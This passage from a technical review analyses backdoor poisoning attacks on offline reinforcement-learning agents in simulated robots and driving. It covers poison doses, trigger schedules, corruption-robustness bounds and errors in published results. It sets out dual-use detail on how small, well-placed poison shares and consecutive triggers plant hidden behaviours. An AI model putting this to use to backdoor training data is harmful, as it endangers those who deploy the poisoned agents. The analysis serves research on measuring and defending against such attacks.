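Tests on two more datasets would separate the explanations. If removing the 10% of records with the largest errors from the clean dataset lowered the return, that would point to missing information. If adding the corresponding poisoned records to the complete clean dataset lowered it, that would point to confusion. Zhao and colleagues tested neither dataset. They also left a CQL agent trained on clean data out of their tables, although they put the normal Hopper return at about 2000.

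### Why corruption bounds say little about the trigger

There is a body of theory on how much a learner can lose when an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of its data. It might seem to offer a guarantee against small doses. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives one for a robust version of value iteration in problems described by d features over H steps. With enough data and even coverage of all the features, the gap between the best possible return and the learned policy's return is at most of order

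$$H^3 d\,\varepsilon$$

The bound is too loose to be useful for the robot tasks if taken literally. With 1,000 steps, one feature and ε = 0.05, it equals 50 million, but a policy can lose at most 1,000 if every reward lies between 0 and 1. It is better read as showing that the loss grows at most linearly with ε. The bound also applies to an algorithm built to resist corruption, and CQL, IQL, BCQ and TD3+BC were not built for that.

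*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures total corruption, ζ, and obtains a loss from corruption of order dζ/n for n data points in the linear case. A lower bound shows that no method can do much better. If ζ stays around √n, the loss is of the same order as without corruption. For a million data points, √n is 1,000, but ζ would be 50,000 if 5% of the records were poisoned and each contributed one unit. Collecting more data would not reduce the loss from corruption if the attacker kept poisoning 5% of it, because ζ/n would stay at 0.05.

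These guarantees compare returns in the clean environment, where the trigger appears rarely or never, so a policy can satisfy them and still do anything in a triggered state. Suppose that 0.1% of clean records look triggered, and that a critic is wrong by 100 points in those states and right everywhere else. Its average error over the clean data is 0.1 points, but its error is 100 points whenever an attacker shows the trigger.

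The bound in the 2021 result also depends on coverage. Let ξ measure how well the data cover the least-covered direction among the features. The bound is informative only if ε is no larger than ξ. If ε is larger, the adversary can corrupt all the data along that direction, and the estimated reward there can be arbitrarily wrong.

This is close to a description of a trigger. If one feature marks the trigger's presence and is active in 0.1% of clean records, ξ can be at most 0.001, and a poison fraction of 5% is fifty times that limit. Near the trigger, poisoned records can far outnumber clean ones, so a robust estimator that discards outliers would discard the clean records.

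Weaker assumptions about data coverage give weaker guarantees. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), which studies learning from human preferences, obtains a loss nearly proportional to ε when the data cover everything uniformly. Under two weaker conditions, the loss grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.05, these three factors are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.47, before multiplying by terms in H and d. Under all three conditions, the guarantees don't cover states that only the attacker produces.

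### Smaller doses in other settings

Some attacks have reportedly worked with far smaller doses, but they poison different things. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacked agents learning four Atari games online and poisoned 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps, equivalent to 20 to 30 records in a dataset of a million. The agents took the attacker's target action in every triggered state tested, and their scores without the trigger were 94% to 100% of normal.

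Unlike someone who only supplies a poisoned file, the BadRL attacker watches training, can override the agent's actions, and tunes the trigger for the chosen states so that learning the backdoor changes the network in the same direction as learning the game. On half of the poisoned steps, it also penalizes other actions in triggered states, which BAFFLE and CS-GBA do not do. BadRL's games also have a short list of actions instead of continuous torques.

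BadRL's way of choosing states is still a useful contrast with CS-GBA's. It uses a simulator to estimate the attack value

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger)$$

which is the return lost by taking the target action a† instead of the best one. This measures the harm the attacker wants to cause, while temporal-difference error measures how badly a clean critic fits a record. Zhao and colleagues describe BadRL's selection as a simple heuristic based on state frequency, which does not match this formula. They have a proxy critic that could estimate a similar quantity, but they did not compare the two rankings.

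Researchers have also studied selection in attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the policy perform badly all the time. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAPA, an attack that alters only actions. It ranks them by Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each action adds to the return, averaged over different subsets of the other actions. SAPA assumes the attacker cannot see rewards, so it scores actions with a network trained on a small set of expert data.

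In those experiments, poisoning randomly selected actions sometimes lowered scores almost as much as SAPA did. BCQ's score on Half-Cheetah fell from 86.7 to 24.8 with random selection and to 23.2 with SAPA. The ranking mattered more for IQL in Walker2D, where the score fell from 109.9 to 62.4 with random selection and to 25.7 with SAPA. He and colleagues do not state what fraction of the data they poisoned, so the minimum dose cannot be estimated from their results. An attack without a trigger also does not need to preserve clean return, which is the main constraint on BAFFLE and CS-GBA.

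### The missing curve below 5%

The nearest thing to a full dose-response curve comes from behavior cloning. Kalra and colleagues varied the share of gas frames with the red patch from 0% to 100% and trained five policies at each setting. Patching 5% of gas frames, the dose described earlier, already gave the attacker almost complete control, and more poison made no difference. Ordinary driving stayed largely stable until the attacker had patched 70% to 80% of gas frames, roughly a third of the dataset. Between those doses, the backdoor worked and a developer would have seen nothing wrong.

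The amount of poison needed depended on the trigger. A patch of random noise, which stands out less than a red square, produced the gas action in about 80% of cases at the 5% setting. Near-perfect control required poisoning 20% to 25% of gas frames, or about 9% to 12% of the dataset. These figures do not apply to CQL or to torques, because the policies have no critic and their recorded actions are all genuine.

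A simple calculation suggests why no single minimum exists. Suppose a share m of clean records look triggered to the network. To reach a local poison share of w, the attacker has to poison a fraction

$$p = \frac{mw}{1 - w + mw}$$

of the dataset, assuming that selection is random and every poisoned record looks triggered.

| Clean records that look triggered | Poison needed for a local share of 50% | Poison needed for a local share of 90% |
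|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 47% |

If the trigger is rare, 1% poison could be more than enough, but even BAFFLE's 10% would barely give the bad action a majority if the trigger is common. The formula also leaves out that the network must see enough examples to learn the trigger. That requirement may be easy to meet, since training goes over the data many times. With 0.1% poison, 500,000 updates on batches of 256 records would show the network poisoned records about 128,000 times.

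The offline experiments with less than 5% poison are isolated data points. Wang and colleagues report that, with roughly 3% poison remaining after the camouflage data were removed, ten consecutive triggered steps lowered TD3+BC's return in Hopper from 3637 to 2703 and BCQ's in Walker2D from 2654 to 1777.

No published study measures how each learner's clean and triggered returns change as the poisoned fraction of the dataset falls from 5% toward zero. Such an experiment would keep the trigger and the bad actions fixed, test fractions such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, repeat every training run several times, and record how often the policy takes the bad action. If good and bad actions are mixed near the trigger, TD3+BC should change gradually as the poisoned fraction rises, while BCQ, IQL and CQL may switch to the bad action within a narrow range of fractions.

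The smaller the poisoned fraction, the more records an inspector must sample to find poison. If 5% of the records are poisoned, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000, and the inspector would still have to recognize the poisoned record on sight.

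## Trigger timing and how far the measured losses can be trusted

The return lost to a backdoor depends on when the attacker shows the trigger as well as on what the policy has learned. Gong and colleagues tested each poisoned policy on two kinds of schedule. On a spaced schedule, the trigger appears for one step every 10, 20 or 50 steps. On a single-run schedule, it appears once, at a randomly chosen step, and stays on for 5, 10 or 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues later used the same six schedules, as did Wang and colleagues.

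A full episode in the robot tasks lasts 1,000 steps, so a trigger every 50 steps gives 20 triggered steps, the same number as a single run of 20. Driving episodes are shorter, about 200 steps on average for clean agents, so a trigger every 10 steps gives about 20 there. The table shows BAFFLE's normalized drop, averaged over nine learners.

| Task | About 20 triggered steps, spaced out | 20 triggered steps in one run |
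|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 12.9% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 14.9% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane | 20.1% | 47.4% |

A 20-step trigger covers 2% of a robot episode, although the BAFFLE paper's introduction gives 5%. A policy that earned nothing during those steps and then performed normally would lose about 2% of its return, so nearly all of the measured loss comes after the trigger ends.

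### What a fall costs

In Hopper and Walker2D, a fall ends the episode. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 3.5 per step in a 1,000-step episode, and it falls as soon as a 20-step trigger appears at step 300. It loses the reward from the remaining 700 steps, which is 2,450, although the 20 triggered steps account for only 70 of that.

A single bad torque often does little harm because the next action can correct it. Twenty in a row leave no normal action in between to help the robot recover, which is probably why the single run does more damage. Spaced triggers give the attacker repeated chances to make the robot fall. If each isolated trigger had a 5% chance of doing so, an invented figure, the robot would last about 640 steps on average with a trigger every 50 steps, 370 with one every 20 and 200 with one every 10. It would also meet fewer triggers than planned, about 13 of the 20 on the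 sparsest schedule, so the two columns in the table match only in the number of triggers scheduled.

Half-Cheetah episodes always run for 1,000 steps, so a large loss means that the robot stayed slow, got stuck or ran backward long after the trigger ended.

### When the single run begins

The starting step matters a great deal if the trigger makes the robot fall. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere in an episode of at most H steps, and that the robot always falls immediately. If its episodes normally last L steps, some runs are scheduled for after the episode has already ended, and the average share of return lost is about

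$$\frac{L}{2H}$$

With H = 1,000, the average loss per run can be at most 50% for a robot that normally stays up throughout and 30% for one that normally lasts 600 steps, however well the policy has learned the backdoor.

BAFFLE reports losses well beyond that limit. In Hopper, when the trigger ran for 20 steps, TD3+BC's return fell from 3564 to 732, an amount the agent normally earns in about 205 steps. Behavior cloning and IQL also kept only 20% to 24% of their clean return. Trigger starts spread evenly over the episode could not produce losses this large, so most triggers must have started early. Gong and colleagues say only that they chose the starting step at random, without giving the range.

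The largest losses in the two later studies are close to the 50% limit. Wang and colleagues draw the trigger's starting step from the whole nominal episode, and none of their single-run losses exceeds 47.8%. The largest loss in Zhao and colleagues' tables is 52%. With 100 test episodes, random variation in the starting steps alone would move the average by about three points, so 52% is compatible with the limit.

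This limit may explain why CS-GBA's Walker2D results show the same 48% loss in three different tests. The CQL policy lost that much with both a 10-step and a 20-step run, and so did a policy trained on randomly selected poison with a 20-step run. If all of these runs brought the robot down nearly every time, the test could not show a difference between the attacks. Triggers every 10 steps have no such limit, because they begin at the start of the episode and keep coming. On that schedule, CS-GBA removed 98% of CQL's return in Hopper.

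Gong and colleagues conclude that triggering the backdoor on consecutive steps is more effective than spacing out the same number of triggered steps. Later experiments support this only for robots that can fall. In Hopper and Walker2D, Zhao and colleagues found that a 20-step run led to a lower return than a trigger every 50 steps in 11 of 12 comparisons. In Half-Cheetah, they found that the spaced triggers did more damage in all six. Wang and colleagues tested only Hopper and Walker2D. Once their camouflage data was removed, the two schedules were nearly equal on average, at 40.6% for the single run and 40.2% for the spaced triggers.

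### Ranking the learners

Among the four main learners in BAFFLE's experiments, TD3+BC had the largest average drop with a 20-step run, at 61.9%, followed by BCQ at 56.5%, IQL at 53.0% and CQL at 49.5%. The table of average drops over the four tasks shows that this order depends on the schedule.

| Trigger schedule | TD3+BC | BCQ | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step in every 10 | 49% | 44% | 36% | 33% |
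| One step in every 20 | 23% | 32% | 23% | 22% |
| One step in every 50 | 10% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| 5 steps in a row | 34% | 23% | 24% | 6% |
| 10 steps in a row | 37% | 34% | 39% | 21% |
| 20 steps in a row | 62% | 57% | 53% | 50% |

TD3+BC has the largest drop with the 20-step run and the smallest with a trigger every 50 steps. CQL has the smallest drop on the other five of the six schedules, though by less than a point with a trigger every 20 steps.

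The order also depends on the task. In Half-Cheetah with a 20-step run, IQL lost 59.4%, CQL 58.9%, TD3+BC 53.4% and BCQ 52.1%, which puts CQL near the top. IQL comes third overall only because it lost so little in the driving task (9.1%). Over the three robot tasks, it lost about 68%, compared with 57% for BCQ.

CQL's low average loss does not show that pessimism protects a policy, because the four learners differ in how they choose actions as well as how they treat values, and they start from different clean policies. CQL's clean policy walked better, which may have helped it recover, and TD3+BC's average includes a driving task it had barely learned.

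Offline SAC is the closest of the nine learners to CQL without its penalty, but its results do not settle the question because it barely learned some of the tasks. Its average combines almost no change in Hopper with a 94.0% drop in Carla-Lane. In Half-Cheetah, its return fell from −300 to −325. That 25-point loss counts as a 33.8% drop because the bottom of the scale is a weak agent's score of −374. For CQL, the same loss would be a 0.5% drop.

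Policies that cannot do the task also distort the averages for whole tasks. In Carla-Lane, the four learners that could drive lost 33.8% on average with a 20-step run, compared with 47.4% for all nine.

### The conflict over Half-Cheetah

Zhao and colleagues reran BAFFLE at its original poison fraction of 10%. For CQL in Half-Cheetah, their results agree well with the original on some trigger schedules but not at all on others. The table shows the original return first and the rerun second.

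| Trigger schedule | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean return) | 4700 / 4695 | 4451 / 4641 | 4635 / 4591 |
| One step in every 10 | 3048 / 2944 | 2804 / 3367 | 2629 / 3569 |
| One step in every 20 | 4016 / 3814 | 3169 / 3704 | 3214 / 4071 |
| One step in every 50 | 4348 / 4338 | 2947 / 4240 | 4123 / 4348 |
| 5 steps in a row | 4429 / 4640 | 3917 / 4612 | 3826 / 4558 |
| 10 steps in a row | 2785 / 4632 | 2504 / 4575 | 2743 / 4539 |
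| 20 steps in a row | 1710 / 4576 | 1586 / 4527 | 2025 / 4484 |

With spaced triggers, the CQL returns in the two studies differ by at most about 5%. CQL loses between 14 and 18 points to each isolated trigger in both studies. The results agree less closely for IQL and BCQ, which lost much more in the original study.

When the trigger lasts 20 steps, the two studies report very different losses. CQL normally earns about 4.7 points per step, so losing 20 steps of reward would lower its score by about 94 points. In the rerun it lost 119 points, as if the robot had stopped for 25 steps and then run on. In the original it lost 2,990 points, equivalent to about 640 steps of reward. Similarly, IQL lost 114 points in the rerun and 2,865 in the original, and BCQ lost 107 in the rerun and 2,610 in the original.

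The gap between the two studies probably comes from something shared by all the policies within each study, rather than from chance in a single training run. In the original study, all eight learners that had learned to run lost between 44% and 73% of their clean return under a 20-step trigger, while all three learners in the rerun lost between 2% and 3%.

An early start explains part of the original loss. If the starting steps had been spread evenly, a robot that earned nothing after the trigger would have lost only about 500 steps of reward on average, so a loss of 640 requires either earlier starts or negative rewards afterward. But timing alone cannot explain why the robots in the rerun lost so little. They must have recovered almost at once, unless the trigger always came near the end of the episode, and the losses of nearly half in the Walker2D tests make that unlikely. A robot that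 is still picking up speed might be easier to overturn, so an early trigger could do harm that a later one would not.

The bad actions may also differ, since each team had to produce its own. One set of torques might tip the robot onto its back when applied for 20 steps, while another only slows it down. Both could cause about the same loss when applied for a single step. The original CQL results look like the first case, because the loss jumps from 271 points with a 5-step run to 1,915 with a 10-step run.

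Another possibility is that the poisoned policies in the rerun stop taking the bad action partway through the run. The trigger fixes only a few readings, and the rest change as the gait breaks down. After several bad steps, the robot may be in a state unlike any in the poisoned records. The policy's response then depends on which readings the trigger fixes and on what the network has learned about unusual postures.

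Software and data versions could also matter. Zhao and colleagues use version 0 of the medium datasets, while Gong and colleagues don't specify the version of their datasets or training library. Clean CQL returns of 4700 and 4695 suggest that ordinary training went much the same way in both studies, but these returns don't reflect the poisoned part of the data or the code that shows the trigger.

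When Zhao and colleagues raised CS-GBA's poison fraction to 10%, showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps cut CQL's Half-Cheetah return from 4696 to 3368. That loss is about what the agent normally earns in 280 steps, so the damage lasted after the trigger ended. At least for CS-GBA, then, the rerun's test code keeps the trigger on long enough to do lasting harm and can detect that harm.

The third study cannot settle the conflict, because Wang and colleagues did not test Half-Cheetah. The obvious next step would be to run both teams' policies through one test script, and Gong and colleagues have published their code and datasets. The script would need to record the starting step, the angle of the robot's body and the reward at each step after the trigger ends. Until someone does this, neither 54% nor 3% is a reliable estimate of what a 20-step trigger does to this robot.

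### Numbers that do not fit together

BAFFLE's main results table contains a few errors that affect its comparisons. One, already noted, is in CQL's Hopper row, where the printed clean return is 3,075 but the percentages imply about 3,530. The table reports drops of 6.4% and 7.3% for the 5-step and 10-step runs, but their listed returns, 3,321 and 3,292, are higher than 3,075.

The printed 3,075 is probably wrong, although the table's average clean return for Hopper was calculated from it. Using 3,530 instead weakens one apparent advantage of CQL. With a trigger every 10 steps, CQL's plain loss in Hopper becomes 38% rather than 28%, almost the same as IQL's 39%.

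The Half-Cheetah row for BEAR has the opposite problem, with plausible returns but wrong percentages. Its return fell from 4100 to 1773 with a 20-step run, a normalized drop of 52.0%, but the table lists 78.9%. Subtracting 1150 instead of the weak agent's −374 reproduces all six printed percentages in the row. That number is the last return in the row for another learner, AWAC, so this looks like a spreadsheet slip. Correcting it lowers the Half-Cheetah average for a 20-step run from 53.9% to 51.0% and BEAR's own average from 61.0% to about 54%.

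A third error is in the IQL result for Carla-Lane, where a fall from 420 to 402 is listed as 23.0% instead of 3.2%. The per-schedule average drops given earlier use 3.2%. None of these errors changes the finding that the backdoor works, but they are as large as many of the differences between learners.

### How much two training runs can differ

BAFFLE averages returns over 100 test episodes, which reduces the effect of chance during testing, but every episode uses the same trained network. A second network trained on the same data from different random starting weights might react differently to the trigger, and none of the three studies reports how much such networks differ. Gong and colleagues did repeat their detection experiments five times.

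A control experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of the variation. To check that deleting camouflage data had strengthened the backdoor, they instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen clean trajectories and trained a new policy. The poison and the camouflage stayed in the dataset, so the response to the trigger should have changed little. The table shows how many points of return each of the two policies lost to a 10-step run of the trigger. A negative number means the policy earned more with the trigger than without it.

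| Task and learner | First policy | Policy trained with fewer clean trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 |
| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | −106 | −303 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 217 | −154 |

The two columns differ by 189 points on average and by 371 in the last row, which is about 22% of that policy's clean return. The deleted trajectories may account for some of this, and six pairs are too few to measure the variation well. Still, differences of one or two hundred points between single policies are weak evidence, and many of the differences in CS-GBA's component tests are no larger. In Walker2D, selecting records by their error gave a return of 452 instead of 2972 with a trigger every 10 steps. That difference is much too large to dismiss in this way, though a repeat would still help.

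Clean returns, measured without the trigger, vary by more than 1,000 points between laboratories. BCQ trained on poisoned walker2d-medium data earned 2883 in the original BAFFLE experiments and 2052 in the rerun of BAFFLE. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it earned 1716 before the camouflage was deleted and 2654 after. The attacks and settings differ, but such a wide spread makes it hard to compare percentage losses across papers.

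Wang and colleagues also ran their own version of BAFFLE, with 10% poison and no camouflage. They replaced its three median readings with six high ones and tested a 10-step run. The average loss over TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL in Hopper and Walker2D was 16.0%, compared with 44% when the same six cases are calculated on the same scale from the original BAFFLE returns. For IQL in Hopper, the loss fell from 80% in the original to 0.0%.

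The change of trigger might explain a weaker backdoor, but not the difference from UBA-ORL's own policies, which used the same six readings. After the camouflage was deleted, these policies had been trained with only about 2.5% to 5% poison, yet in five of the six cases they lost more than the policies trained with 10%. For IQL in Hopper, they lost 39.3%, compared with 0.0% at 10% poison. More poison may sometimes produce a weaker backdoor, or single training runs may vary by tens of points. Wang and colleagues also chose the mix of poison and camouflage separately for each case, and choosing among several settings tends to favor ones that happened to turn out well.

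Losses can vary irregularly with trigger timing even when the trained network stays the same. In BAFFLE's Half-Cheetah tests, IQL lost 26.6% with a trigger every 20 steps and 31.2% with one every 50, although the second schedule has fewer than half as many triggers. Variation between test episodes could cause this. The robot's stride could also cause it, because triggers at fixed intervals may keep arriving at the same point in the gait. If so, the best interval for an attacker would depend on how fast the robot runs. Random gaps between triggers would remove this alignment with the stride.

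### Measured almost entirely in simulation

Most of the returns reported in BAFFLE, CS-GBA and UBA-ORL come from three small simulated robots, and none of the studies ran a poisoned policy on a physical robot. Wang and colleagues mention recommendation, online bidding and transport planning as possible targets, but describe these as an untested hypothesis.

The size of the loss also depends on each simulator's rules for ending an episode. In Hopper and Walker2D, one stumble at step 200 can end the episode and reduce the return by 80%. A recommendation system normally keeps running after a few bad suggestions, and might lose only the value of those suggestions.
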